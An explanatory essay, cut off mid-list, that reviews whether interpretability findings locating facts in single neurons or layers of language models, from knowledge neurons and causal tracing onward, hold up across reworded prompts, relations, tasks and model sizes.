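# Do Single-Neuron and Single-Layer Interpretability Findings Generalise Across Prompts and Model Scales?

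## How a neuron or layer is identified as the site of a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or a missing word, in a text. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a good model gives "Dublin" a high probability. The model learned this fact during training, which adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights to make its predictions more accurate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the internal parts of such networks compute, have tried to find where in the network such facts are stored. They usually change one small part of the network and treat a large change in the output as a sign that the part holds the fact. Identifying the components responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge is called localisation.

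An experiment that locates a fact in a model tests particular sentences on a particular trained model. Readers usually draw a wider conclusion, such as that a model keeps capital cities in a few neurons near its top, or that language models in general recall facts in their middle layers. Two studies established this approach. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) traced facts to single neurons, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced them to a band of layers. Their shared idea is now called the Knowledge Neuron Thesis. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that a model recalls facts through certain weights, much as one looks up an entry in a memory.

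### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in BERT-base, the small Google model that Dai and colleagues studied. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 48 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network" instead). Each block computes a new vector, and the model adds it to what is already there. For token position i and layer l:

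h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h is the running vector, a is the attention block's contribution and m is the MLP block's. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because the blocks only add to it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-style models do this at the last position to predict the next token, while BERT does it at a blank in the middle of a sentence.

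Attention moves information from one position to another. In GPT-style models it can use only earlier tokens, while in BERT it uses tokens on both sides of the blank. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is one MLP neuron. BERT-base has 3,072 of them in each layer, or 36,864 in all.

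One can rewrite the block as a sum with one term per neuron, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025):

MLP(x) = φ(x·k₁) v₁ + φ(x·k₂) v₂ + … + a constant

Ignoring a small offset, the product x·k measures how well the incoming vector x matches the neuron's input weights k. Applying φ to this product gives the neuron's activation. The activation multiplies a fixed output vector v, so a neuron with activation 2 adds 2v to the stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed interpreting this sum as a memory. They conjectured that each k is a key that captures some pattern in the text, and that the corresponding v is a value that represents the tokens likely to follow it. If so, a fact could be a key that matches "capital of Ireland", paired with a value that favours "Dublin".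 Both founding studies start from this interpretation.

### Ablation, patching, necessity and sufficiency

The simplest way to test a component is ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, since 0 has no special meaning for most activations. However, ablation doesn't show which information in the activation mattered. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an activation may carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating the activation damages the answer if any of these matters.

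Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. The components this identifies depend on how the two prompts differ. If the first prompt is the Colosseum sentence and the second is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, so if a patch moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the patched activation depends on the landmark. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would identify components that depend on the language.

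Patching can be done in two directions. Copying a clean activation into a run with a corrupted prompt (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests measure different things and can give different results. Suppose two neurons, A and B, feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one input, restoring A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A has no visible effect because B still provides the input C needs. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss A in one of these circuits.

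Researchers disagree somewhat about what "necessary" should mean. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for the counterfactual claim that the output on a specific input would have been different without the component. They argue that such a claim requires an explicit model of what stays fixed while the component changes, and that average results from ablation do not provide one. They still regard testing in both directions as a practical step forward. Most studies of neurons and layers use a weaker sense, in which a component is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour on the prompts the researchers tried. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold for those prompts and do not show what happens on others.

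### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues looked for facts one neuron at a time. They took a fact as a triplet, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin, and put it to BERT-base as a sentence with the answer left blank: "The capital of Ireland is __". Then they asked how much each MLP neuron at the blank contributes to the probability P of the correct answer. Their score adapts integrated gradients, an existing method for dividing up credit for a network's output. Write w̄ for the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and let α slide from 0 to 1:

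Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, measures how steeply the answer's probability changes at each point, and adds up the measurements. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum of 20 steps.

As written, the formula varies only one neuron and holds everything else fixed, so adding up the slopes gives the total rise in probability, Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0). For example, if "Dublin" has probability 0.42 with the neuron at its normal value and 0.30 with the neuron at zero (invented numbers), the score is 0.12. A high score therefore means that zeroing this neuron on this prompt would lower the probability of this word. The score alone does not distinguish a neuron that stores the fact from one that helps for another reason, such as making city names more likely in general.

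Dai and colleagues saw this problem and used paraphrases to deal with it. They reasoned that different wordings of one fact should share the neurons that express the fact, and should not share neurons that respond to syntax or to particular words, provided the wordings are diverse enough. Their prompts came from ParaRel, an expert-made collection of sentence templates. For membership, one template reads "X is a member of Y" and another "X belongs to the organization of Y". They kept the 34 relations that had at least four templates, with 8.63 templates per relation on average, which gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. The selection then ran as follows:

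1. For each prompt, score every neuron and keep those above 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
2. Keep only the neurons that survive in more than a set share of the fact's prompts. The share starts at 70%.
3. Raise or lower that share in steps of 5 percentage points, separately for each relation, until the average number of neurons per fact lies between 2 and 5.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but in the third step they had tuned the threshold to leave two to five, and would have done so however widely the model spread the fact. The small number therefore reflects how they set up the search, although people often cite the study as showing that a fact sits in two to five neurons. The paraphrase filter removes neurons that respond to something only one wording contains, but it can't remove neurons that respond to something all the wordings share besides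 the fact, such as the name "Ireland" or the expectation of a city.

Comparing facts gives better evidence that the neurons are specific. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about three in ten, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For a baseline, Dai and colleagues selected neurons by raw activation instead of attribution score, and the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. So their method picked out neurons that differ from fact to fact, at least in BERT. But in *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran the attribution on 20 prompts at the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found largely the same neurons for nearly every fact.

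Dai and colleagues then found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on the baseline neurons changed it by −1.47% and −1.27%. These are relative changes, so an answer with probability 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 and may well remain the model's top answer. Niu and colleagues later ran the procedure on grammatical agreement, where one can count flipped choices exactly, and zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's predictions. The test is also somewhat circular, because the score already estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron, so zeroing high-scoring neurons should lower the probability. The direction of the change is therefore much less informative than its size and the contrast with the baseline.

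Dai and colleagues also measured how strongly the knowledge neurons fired on sentences from the Bing search engine, which had not been used to select the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), 0.019 on sentences with the subject alone, and −0.018 on random ones. For the Dublin fact, its two neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and −0.30 on one about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. This is probably the strongest result in the study, since the neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as the two names. However, activation alone does not show that the model needs these neurons.

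Most of the knowledge neurons were in the topmost layers of BERT-base, the only model in the experiments. Dai and colleagues thought their method would carry over easily to other models. They acknowledged that they had studied only factual knowledge, using fill-in-the-blank questions with single-word answers, and had left the interactions between knowledge neurons largely unexplored.

### Causal tracing

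Meng and colleagues used patching to answer a similar question about GPT-style models. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on one prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. This obscures the subject, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The restored run starts with the same noise, but the researchers put back the clean activation at one token position in one layer, and the model computes the rest from there. If the right answer returns, the restored activation carried enough information about the subject to recover that answer. This method is a form of denoising, as described above, so it tests sufficiency.

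The total effect is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run, and measures how much the noise lowered that probability. The indirect effect of a component is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run, and measures how far restoring that component reverses the drop.

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that "Seattle" has probability 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 when noise is added to the subject. To illustrate the arithmetic with a hypothetical value, suppose that restoring some block of MLP outputs raises the probability to 0.6.

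- Total effect: 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922
- Raw (indirect) effect: 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599
- Fractional effect: 0.599 ÷ 0.922 ≈ 0.65

The fractional version, which Hase and colleagues use, puts every prompt on one scale, where 0 means that the restoration did nothing and 1 means that it repaired all the damage. The two versions can rank prompts differently. If another prompt went from 0.30 clean to 0.10 with noise and back to 0.25 when restored, its raw effect would be 0.15, against 0.599 for the Space Needle, but its fractional effect would be 0.75, against 0.65. The fractions for different sites do not have to add up to 1, since restoring either of two sites may be enough to set the later computation right. Another block of layers could also score 0.65 on the Space Needle prompt, so the score does not mean that 65% of the fact is stored in the restored block.

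Meng and colleagues averaged results across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. One of the two places that stood out was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the prediction is read from there. The other, which they called the early site, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (for the Space Needle, the "le" that ends "Needle"). Restoring the residual stream there, at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, a little under half of the total.

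A restored residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so this number does not isolate layer 15's own contribution. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. The MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points at the early site, against 1.6 points for attention at the same token. However, the appendix reports that restoring the output of a single MLP block generally had a negligible effect. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring blocks at once, out of 48, in a window centred on layer 17. The experiment therefore located a stretch of about a fifth of the network's depth. In the familiar plot with a sharp peak at one layer, each point shows the effect of restoring a whole window centred on that layer.

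To test whether the MLP blocks contribute to recalling the fact, Meng and colleagues restored the clean residual stream but froze the MLP outputs at the subject token in their corrupted state. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. They proposed that the middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it to the stream, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well, so their hypothesis concerned a range of layers rather than a single one. They then used an editing method named ROME to rewrite facts by changing the weights of a single middle layer, and took its success as further support for the hypothesis, but later studies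 dispute that inference.

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces in four other models: GPT-2 Medium (334 million weights), GPT-2 Large (774 million), and two from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They concluded that the early site, the MLP blocks at the last subject token, keeps a large indirect effect across sizes and design variations, "although the layers where effects peak are different from one model to another". In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2, and they said it may play a larger part in storing facts there. These four and the original model are all GPT-style. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing in newer families and found that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more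 than the MLP blocks.

Meng and colleagues also varied the corruption. Their standard noise was Gaussian, with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. When they corrupted the token after the subject too, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated at the last subject token. Uniform noise and noise that matched the actual mean and covariance of the token vectors both worked, but with smaller effects. Noise of only one standard deviation did so little damage that there was little to restore. They called the method robust under different noise configurations, which is fair for the settings they tried, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results depend heavily on the noise level.

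Meng and colleagues also reported several exceptions that the averages hide. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was mostly the title "Madame". When the model predicted with low confidence which instrument a person plays, no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing". Niu and colleagues later reported that many individual facts show no clear division between an early and a late site.

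The two founding studies seem to contradict each other, as Niu and colleagues point out, because one places facts in the top layers and the other in the middle. Part of the mismatch may come from where each study looked. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so their search could not have found a site at the subject's name. Meng and colleagues searched every position, in models that read from left to right. They also mapped integrated gradients for some of their prompts, and the maps were scattered, with no sign of the early site. They computed these gradients for whole vectors, without the paraphrase filter, so this is not a direct test of knowledge neurons. It does suggest that two reasonable measures of importance can point to different places in the same model on the same prompt.

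### From one output to "where the concept is"

If a trace is as strong as the hypothetical one above, it is safe to conclude only that restoring these activations raised the probability of one word, on this prompt, in this model and under this noise. "The model stores the location of the Space Needle here" is a stronger claim, and "this is where the model represents cities" is stronger still. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attributed this to unsettled terminology (words like "encodes" can mean several things) rather than to bad experiments.

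In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) shows that an attention head can pass several tests of its role in a task and still fail to transfer the task's operation to another prompt. The same logic applies to neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, roughly a 6.5-fold fall in probability, and did much less damage to other kinds of problem. Simple classifiers could read information about the task from the selected heads. After the leading head was zeroed, restoring its clean activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Most readers would take this as evidence that the head handles time addition. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer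 by 1.209. However, a control patch from a prompt with the *same* operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head carried something broad about the prompt, and the patch did not transfer addition as such. Quirke ran the full version of this test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer in any of them.

So a claim can be broadened only when the result still holds under changed conditions. The table lists six conditions that can be changed, what one could claim if the result held after each change, and how far the two founding studies went in testing them.

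| What changes | What one may say if the result holds | Dai and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The site belongs to the fact and not to one sentence | 8.63 templates per relation on average, but as a filter, so some agreement is built in | Averages over 1,000 prompts; paraphrases only in the editing tests |
| Relation | The site serves more than one kind of fact | 34 relations, with almost no shared neurons between them | Many relations, pooled into one average |
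| Task | The site holds knowledge that the model uses in other ways too | Fill-in-the-blank only | Completing factual statements only |
| Seed (the random starting point of training) | The site is not an accident of one training run | Not tested | Not tested |
| Size | The site is there in smaller and larger models | One size | 334 million to 20 billion weights |
| Family | The site is a feature of language models generally | BERT only | GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, all GPT-style |

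The first three rows are enough for someone who wants to know where one particular model stores a fact, perhaps in order to correct it, but a claim that "language models" store facts in middle MLP layers needs all six. Even if a site survives every change, that does not show it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate claim, which requires ruling out other routes to the same output.

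At each step, the site and its effect may each stay the same or change, and the two are easy to confuse. The site is stable if the search finds the same neuron or layer again. The effect is stable if intervening on the original neuron or layer still changes the output as much. If the Space Needle prompt is reworded, the highest-scoring neuron might be a different one, even though zeroing the old one still lowers the probability of "Seattle" by just as much. In that case, only the effect is stable. Alternatively, the search might return the same layers while the fractional effect falls from 0.65 to 0.10, so that only the site is stable. A study that measures one kind of stability therefore doesn't establish the other.

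To compare sites across models with different seeds, sizes or families, a researcher has to define what counts as the same neuron or layer. Neuron 2,141 in one trained network has no reason to correspond to neuron 2,141 in another. The counterpart might instead be a neuron that fires on the same text, or a layer at a similar depth. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several such "axes of correspondence" along which a claim about one model might carry over to another. The choice of axis can determine whether a finding appears to generalise. Layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers is about a third of the way up, which corresponds to layer 9 of GPT-J's 28. If the effect in GPT-J peaked at layer 9, a researcher comparing relative depths would report that the site is stable, while one comparing layer numbers would report that it moved.

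## Locating the same fact from reworded prompts

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact, so their results cannot show how much the neurons vary between wordings. Measuring that requires searching each wording separately and comparing the neurons found. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Knowledge Localization* for 27,610 facts in 36 relations from ParaRel, the same collection of templates. They used GPT-2 and two Meta models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, which have about 7 and 8 billion weights. For many facts, they found mostly different neurons for each wording.

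They scored the neurons with three methods so that the result would not depend on just one. The first is the attribution score of Dai and colleagues. The second replaces the words of the prompt one at a time with a placeholder, and the third starts from a prompt made up of end-of-text markers instead of from zero activation. Because all three add up gradients along a path, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

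### How much the neuron sets overlap

Chen and colleagues gave each fact a consistency score, which has a strict and a relaxed form. If Nᵢ is the set of neurons found with wording i, then for k wordings:

strict score = |N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ Nₖ| ÷ |N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ|

relaxed score = (number of neurons in at least two of the sets) ÷ |N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ|

Suppose three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}, which together contain six neurons. No neuron is in all three sets, so the strict score is 0. Only neuron b is in two of them, so the relaxed score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The relaxed score is lenient because, with nine wordings, a neuron that only two of them share counts as much as one that all nine share. Chen and colleagues chose it so that small errors in the search would not make a fact look inconsistent.

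They then called a fact consistent if its relaxed score was above a threshold and inconsistent if it was below. One threshold was 0.1 for every model. The other was set for each model using Otsu's method, which picks the cut that best separates the scores into two groups. The percentages below are the share of facts that were inconsistent under all three scoring methods.

| Model | Inconsistent at the fixed threshold (0.1) | Otsu threshold | Inconsistent at the Otsu threshold |
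|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | about 0.15 | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | about 0.17 | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | about 0.08 | 70% |

Whether the share of inconsistent facts rises from LLaMA2-7b to LLaMA3-8b depends on the threshold. With the fixed threshold, it rises from 55% to 77%. With Otsu's method, it stays at 70% because the threshold drops by half. Under Otsu's method, the invented fact above, which scores 1/6, would count as inconsistent in LLaMA2-7b but consistent in LLaMA3-8b.

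Averaging the two groups' mean scores, weighted by group size, avoids the threshold. With the attribution score of Dai and colleagues, the average is about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 in LLaMA3-8b. The overlap therefore did shrink in the newer Llama model, but the two Llama models are almost the same size, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of scale.

How low the scores are matters more than the trend. Even the facts that counted as consistent at the fixed threshold had average scores of only about 0.2, so roughly four in five of their neurons turned up for only one wording. Chen and colleagues also report t-statistics of up to 236 for the difference between consistent and inconsistent facts. These are not further evidence of a difference, because the facts had been sorted into the two groups by score, so the averages were bound to differ.

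A high overlap score would not show that the neurons store the fact, either. Some of the overlap may come from general-purpose neurons, like those Balogh found recurring across different facts in GPT-2 Small. In that model, zeroing each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas zeroing neurons that stored the fact would be expected to lower it. One way to rule out such neurons is to check that different facts share fewer neurons than different wordings of the same fact do.

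### Erasing the neurons found with one wording

The overlap scores describe where the search lands. To test whether the other wordings rely on the same neurons, Chen and colleagues took the neurons found with one wording, set the corresponding MLP weights to zero, and put the question to the model again in that wording and in others. They also asked unrelated questions and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. For LLaMA3-8b the results were:

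| Facts | Neurons erased | Errors on the wording searched | Errors on other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

The damage carried over fully to the other wordings for consistent facts, but hardly at all for inconsistent ones. The same gap appears in the other models (50% versus 9% in GPT-2, and 36% versus 11% in LLaMA2-7b).

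If the search had picked different neurons from one large shared population, erasing them should have hurt performance on every wording about equally. The erasure test is therefore better evidence than the overlap scores.

However, the effects are modest. Even in the wording used for the search, the model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, so most answers did not depend on the erased neurons. Erasing the neurons from all wordings raised the errors on inconsistent facts to 40%, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers and more than doubled the perplexity. With so much general damage, a lost answer is not evidence that the fact was in those neurons. Chen and colleagues did not erase an equally large random set of neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss would have occurred with any set of that size.

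### Whether neurons belong to questions

Chen and colleagues concluded that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons correspond to a particular wording of the question rather than to the fact, and that the attention blocks select which of these neurons become active. They call this view query localisation, and regard the older view that each fact is stored in a few fixed neurons as a simplification of it.

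To test the link between neurons and questions, the researchers suppressed or amplified several sets of neurons and measured the probability of the answer. The neurons found for a given wording had a large effect on that wording, but the search method almost guaranteed this. Neurons found for other wordings had much less effect when the fact was inconsistent. The search method did not guarantee this result, which agrees with the erasure test. The neurons common to all the other wordings also had a weak effect, but this is uninformative because an inconsistent fact may have few or no such neurons.

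The evidence about attention is weaker. Chen and colleagues reduced attention scores at the positions and heads where they were high. This lowered the activations of the neurons linked to the prompt's wording and the probability of the answer, while neurons linked to other wordings and random neurons changed little. But attention supplies part of an MLP block's input, so neurons that respond to the subject will activate less whenever they receive less information about it, whether or not attention selects among several stored copies of a fact. A better test would transplant the attention pattern from one wording into another and check whether the first wording's neurons activate.

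One of Chen and colleagues' own results fits query localisation poorly. They devised a new score that is higher for neurons whose attribution is high on average across all wordings and varies little between them. Erasing the neurons selected by this score caused errors on 30% of the other wordings for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, compared with 4% before. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and the model kept 88% of its unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view, but if the neurons belonged only to particular wordings, no small set should work for all of them. It seems more likely that each wording uses some neurons of its own and some shared with the others, and that a search with one prompt tends to find the wording's own neurons. However, the wordings that showed the improvement had also been used to choose the neurons, which weakens the test.

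How well a finding carries over to reworded prompts also depends on the unit studied. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, trained Google's Gemma-2 models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's Social Security number, with six wordings each, and then tried to erase them. Erasing neurons worked on about 65% of the original questions but only about 25% of the rewordings. They also tried erasing features, which are patterns across many neurons that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. This worked on about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the rewordings, and did less harm to unrelated answers than erasing neurons did. Rewordings may therefore share patterns across neurons even when the individual neurons differ. However, facts that a model has only just learned may behave differently from those it learned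 in its main training.

### Changes in the model and errors in the search

Low overlap between the neurons found for different wordings can also come from the search method. Every method keeps only the neurons that score above some cutoff, so a neuron that scores just above it on one wording and just below it on another counts as a disagreement. Judging how much this matters requires knowing how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

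*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes such a baseline, for circuits instead of neurons. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together reproduce a behaviour, in this case rating a text on a scale. In one task on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction shared 74.9% of their connections, by the same measure as the strict score above. Circuits from two halves of the same data, with no rewording, shared 65–70%, and random sets shared less than 5%. So this rewording changed the circuit no more than a fresh sample of data did. However, the rewording was light, and the search pooled many prompts, which smooths out differences that would show on a single fact.

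A circuit search that uses a single prompt can fail badly. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit found with one question may not reproduce the model's performance on that question, while circuits found with paraphrases of it do. In such a case, the circuits differ because one search failed, and this is not evidence that the model processes the wordings differently.

Search error explains only part of the variation between circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups, whereas random error would have lowered the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues argue that different templates activate different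 circuits. Because a task can be written in countless templates, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

But two circuits with different parts may still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights) that were copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million weights, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the same condition also gave different circuits. The study did not vary the prompts' wording, so it does not refute Wu and colleagues, but it shows that researchers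 should test a circuit from one condition on another before concluding that the model works differently.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran this kind of test on neurons. The questions took two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons. In this example, copying their activations from a run on the simpler question about the main character pushed the answer from "Scar" towards "Simba". Yavuz then patched every combination of the same 12 neurons on the original question and on rephrasings of it. The combinations ranked almost identically by effect across wordings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights. On other questions, the same combinations had only a small fraction of their original effect.

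These neurons look far more stable than those of Chen and colleagues, but the tests differ. A rank correlation measures whether the order of the effects is stable, not whether their size is, and Yavuz counted only rephrasings that the model still answered correctly by a clear margin. The prompt format probably matters too. Yavuz intervened at the last token of prompts that all had the same question-and-answer layout, whereas ParaRel sentences break off at different words, such as "is a member of" and "belongs to the organization of", so neurons at the end of the prompt have different text to respond to. Searching at the subject's name avoids that difference, and *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons there that can be found again when the name is replaced by an alias, an acronym or a misspelling.

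Stability across wordings does not establish that a neuron carries the fact. In another experiment, on questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose effects also kept their ranking on rephrasings (0.96 to 1.00). Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on these neurons to answer, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

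The layer to which a fact is traced can also change with the prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied causal tracing to four types of prompt about facts such as the current year, and found no layer or token position that stood out consistently across them.

### From templates to varied text

Even a varied set of templates covers very little of the text a model may process. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a narrow sample can mislead. They fed 624,712 sentences from four sources to BERT-base and looked for the ten sentences in each source that most activated a given neuron. Their neurons were entries in the 768-number vector that the last layer produces at the start of a sentence, not MLP neurons.

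The main example is neuron 221. Among Quora questions, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

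Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources of sentences. Random directions in the vector space have no special role in the model, but their top sentences showed a pattern about as often (82%). So a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences does not show that the neuron is a natural unit of the model.

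"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion mainly to geometry. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region for each source. Neighbouring sentences also tend to be similar in meaning, so the top ten often have something in common even if the direction represents nothing. The annotators also contributed, because some found patterns much more readily than others.

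Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources, so most trends found in one source do not carry over to the rest. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one source and almost none in all four, so a few directions do seem to have a general meaning.

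This study measured activations without intervening on the neurons, so it does not show that a neuron's causal effect changes with the text. It does expose a gap in the evidence for knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues checked that their neurons fired on web sentences about the right fact, but this does not establish what else makes them fire. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular token are less prone to the illusion, especially when the sentences come from a diverse collection. But its check required only that a neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of that collection, and neuron 221 shows that a neuron can appear to have a different meaning in each of two sources.

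An intervention can become less effective on more varied text even when its effect is still strongest in the same layers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that patching late layers reversed a model's behaviour in 77–92% of cases on their own prompts but only about 12% on more varied text, although the effect still peaked in the late layers.

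## Changing the relation or the task

Rewording a question leaves the fact unchanged. A harder test uses new facts with the same relation, facts with a different relation, or a different task. If some neurons are specific to the relation "father of", zeroing them should damage answers about fathers who were not in the facts used to find those neurons, but leave answers about company headquarters unchanged.

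Dai and colleagues found almost no neurons shared between relations, but they were looking for the few neurons that express a single fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of its subject.

### Neurons for a relation

Liu and colleagues studied two sizes of Meta's Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion weights (7B and 13B). They chose 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, such as a person's mother, a company's chief executive and a star's constellation. For each relation they set aside 50 facts for testing and ran the search on the others, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. No subject appeared in both groups. The search had four steps:

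1. Combine the prompts for the relation with four times as many prompts for other relations.
2. Average each neuron's output over the tokens of each prompt.
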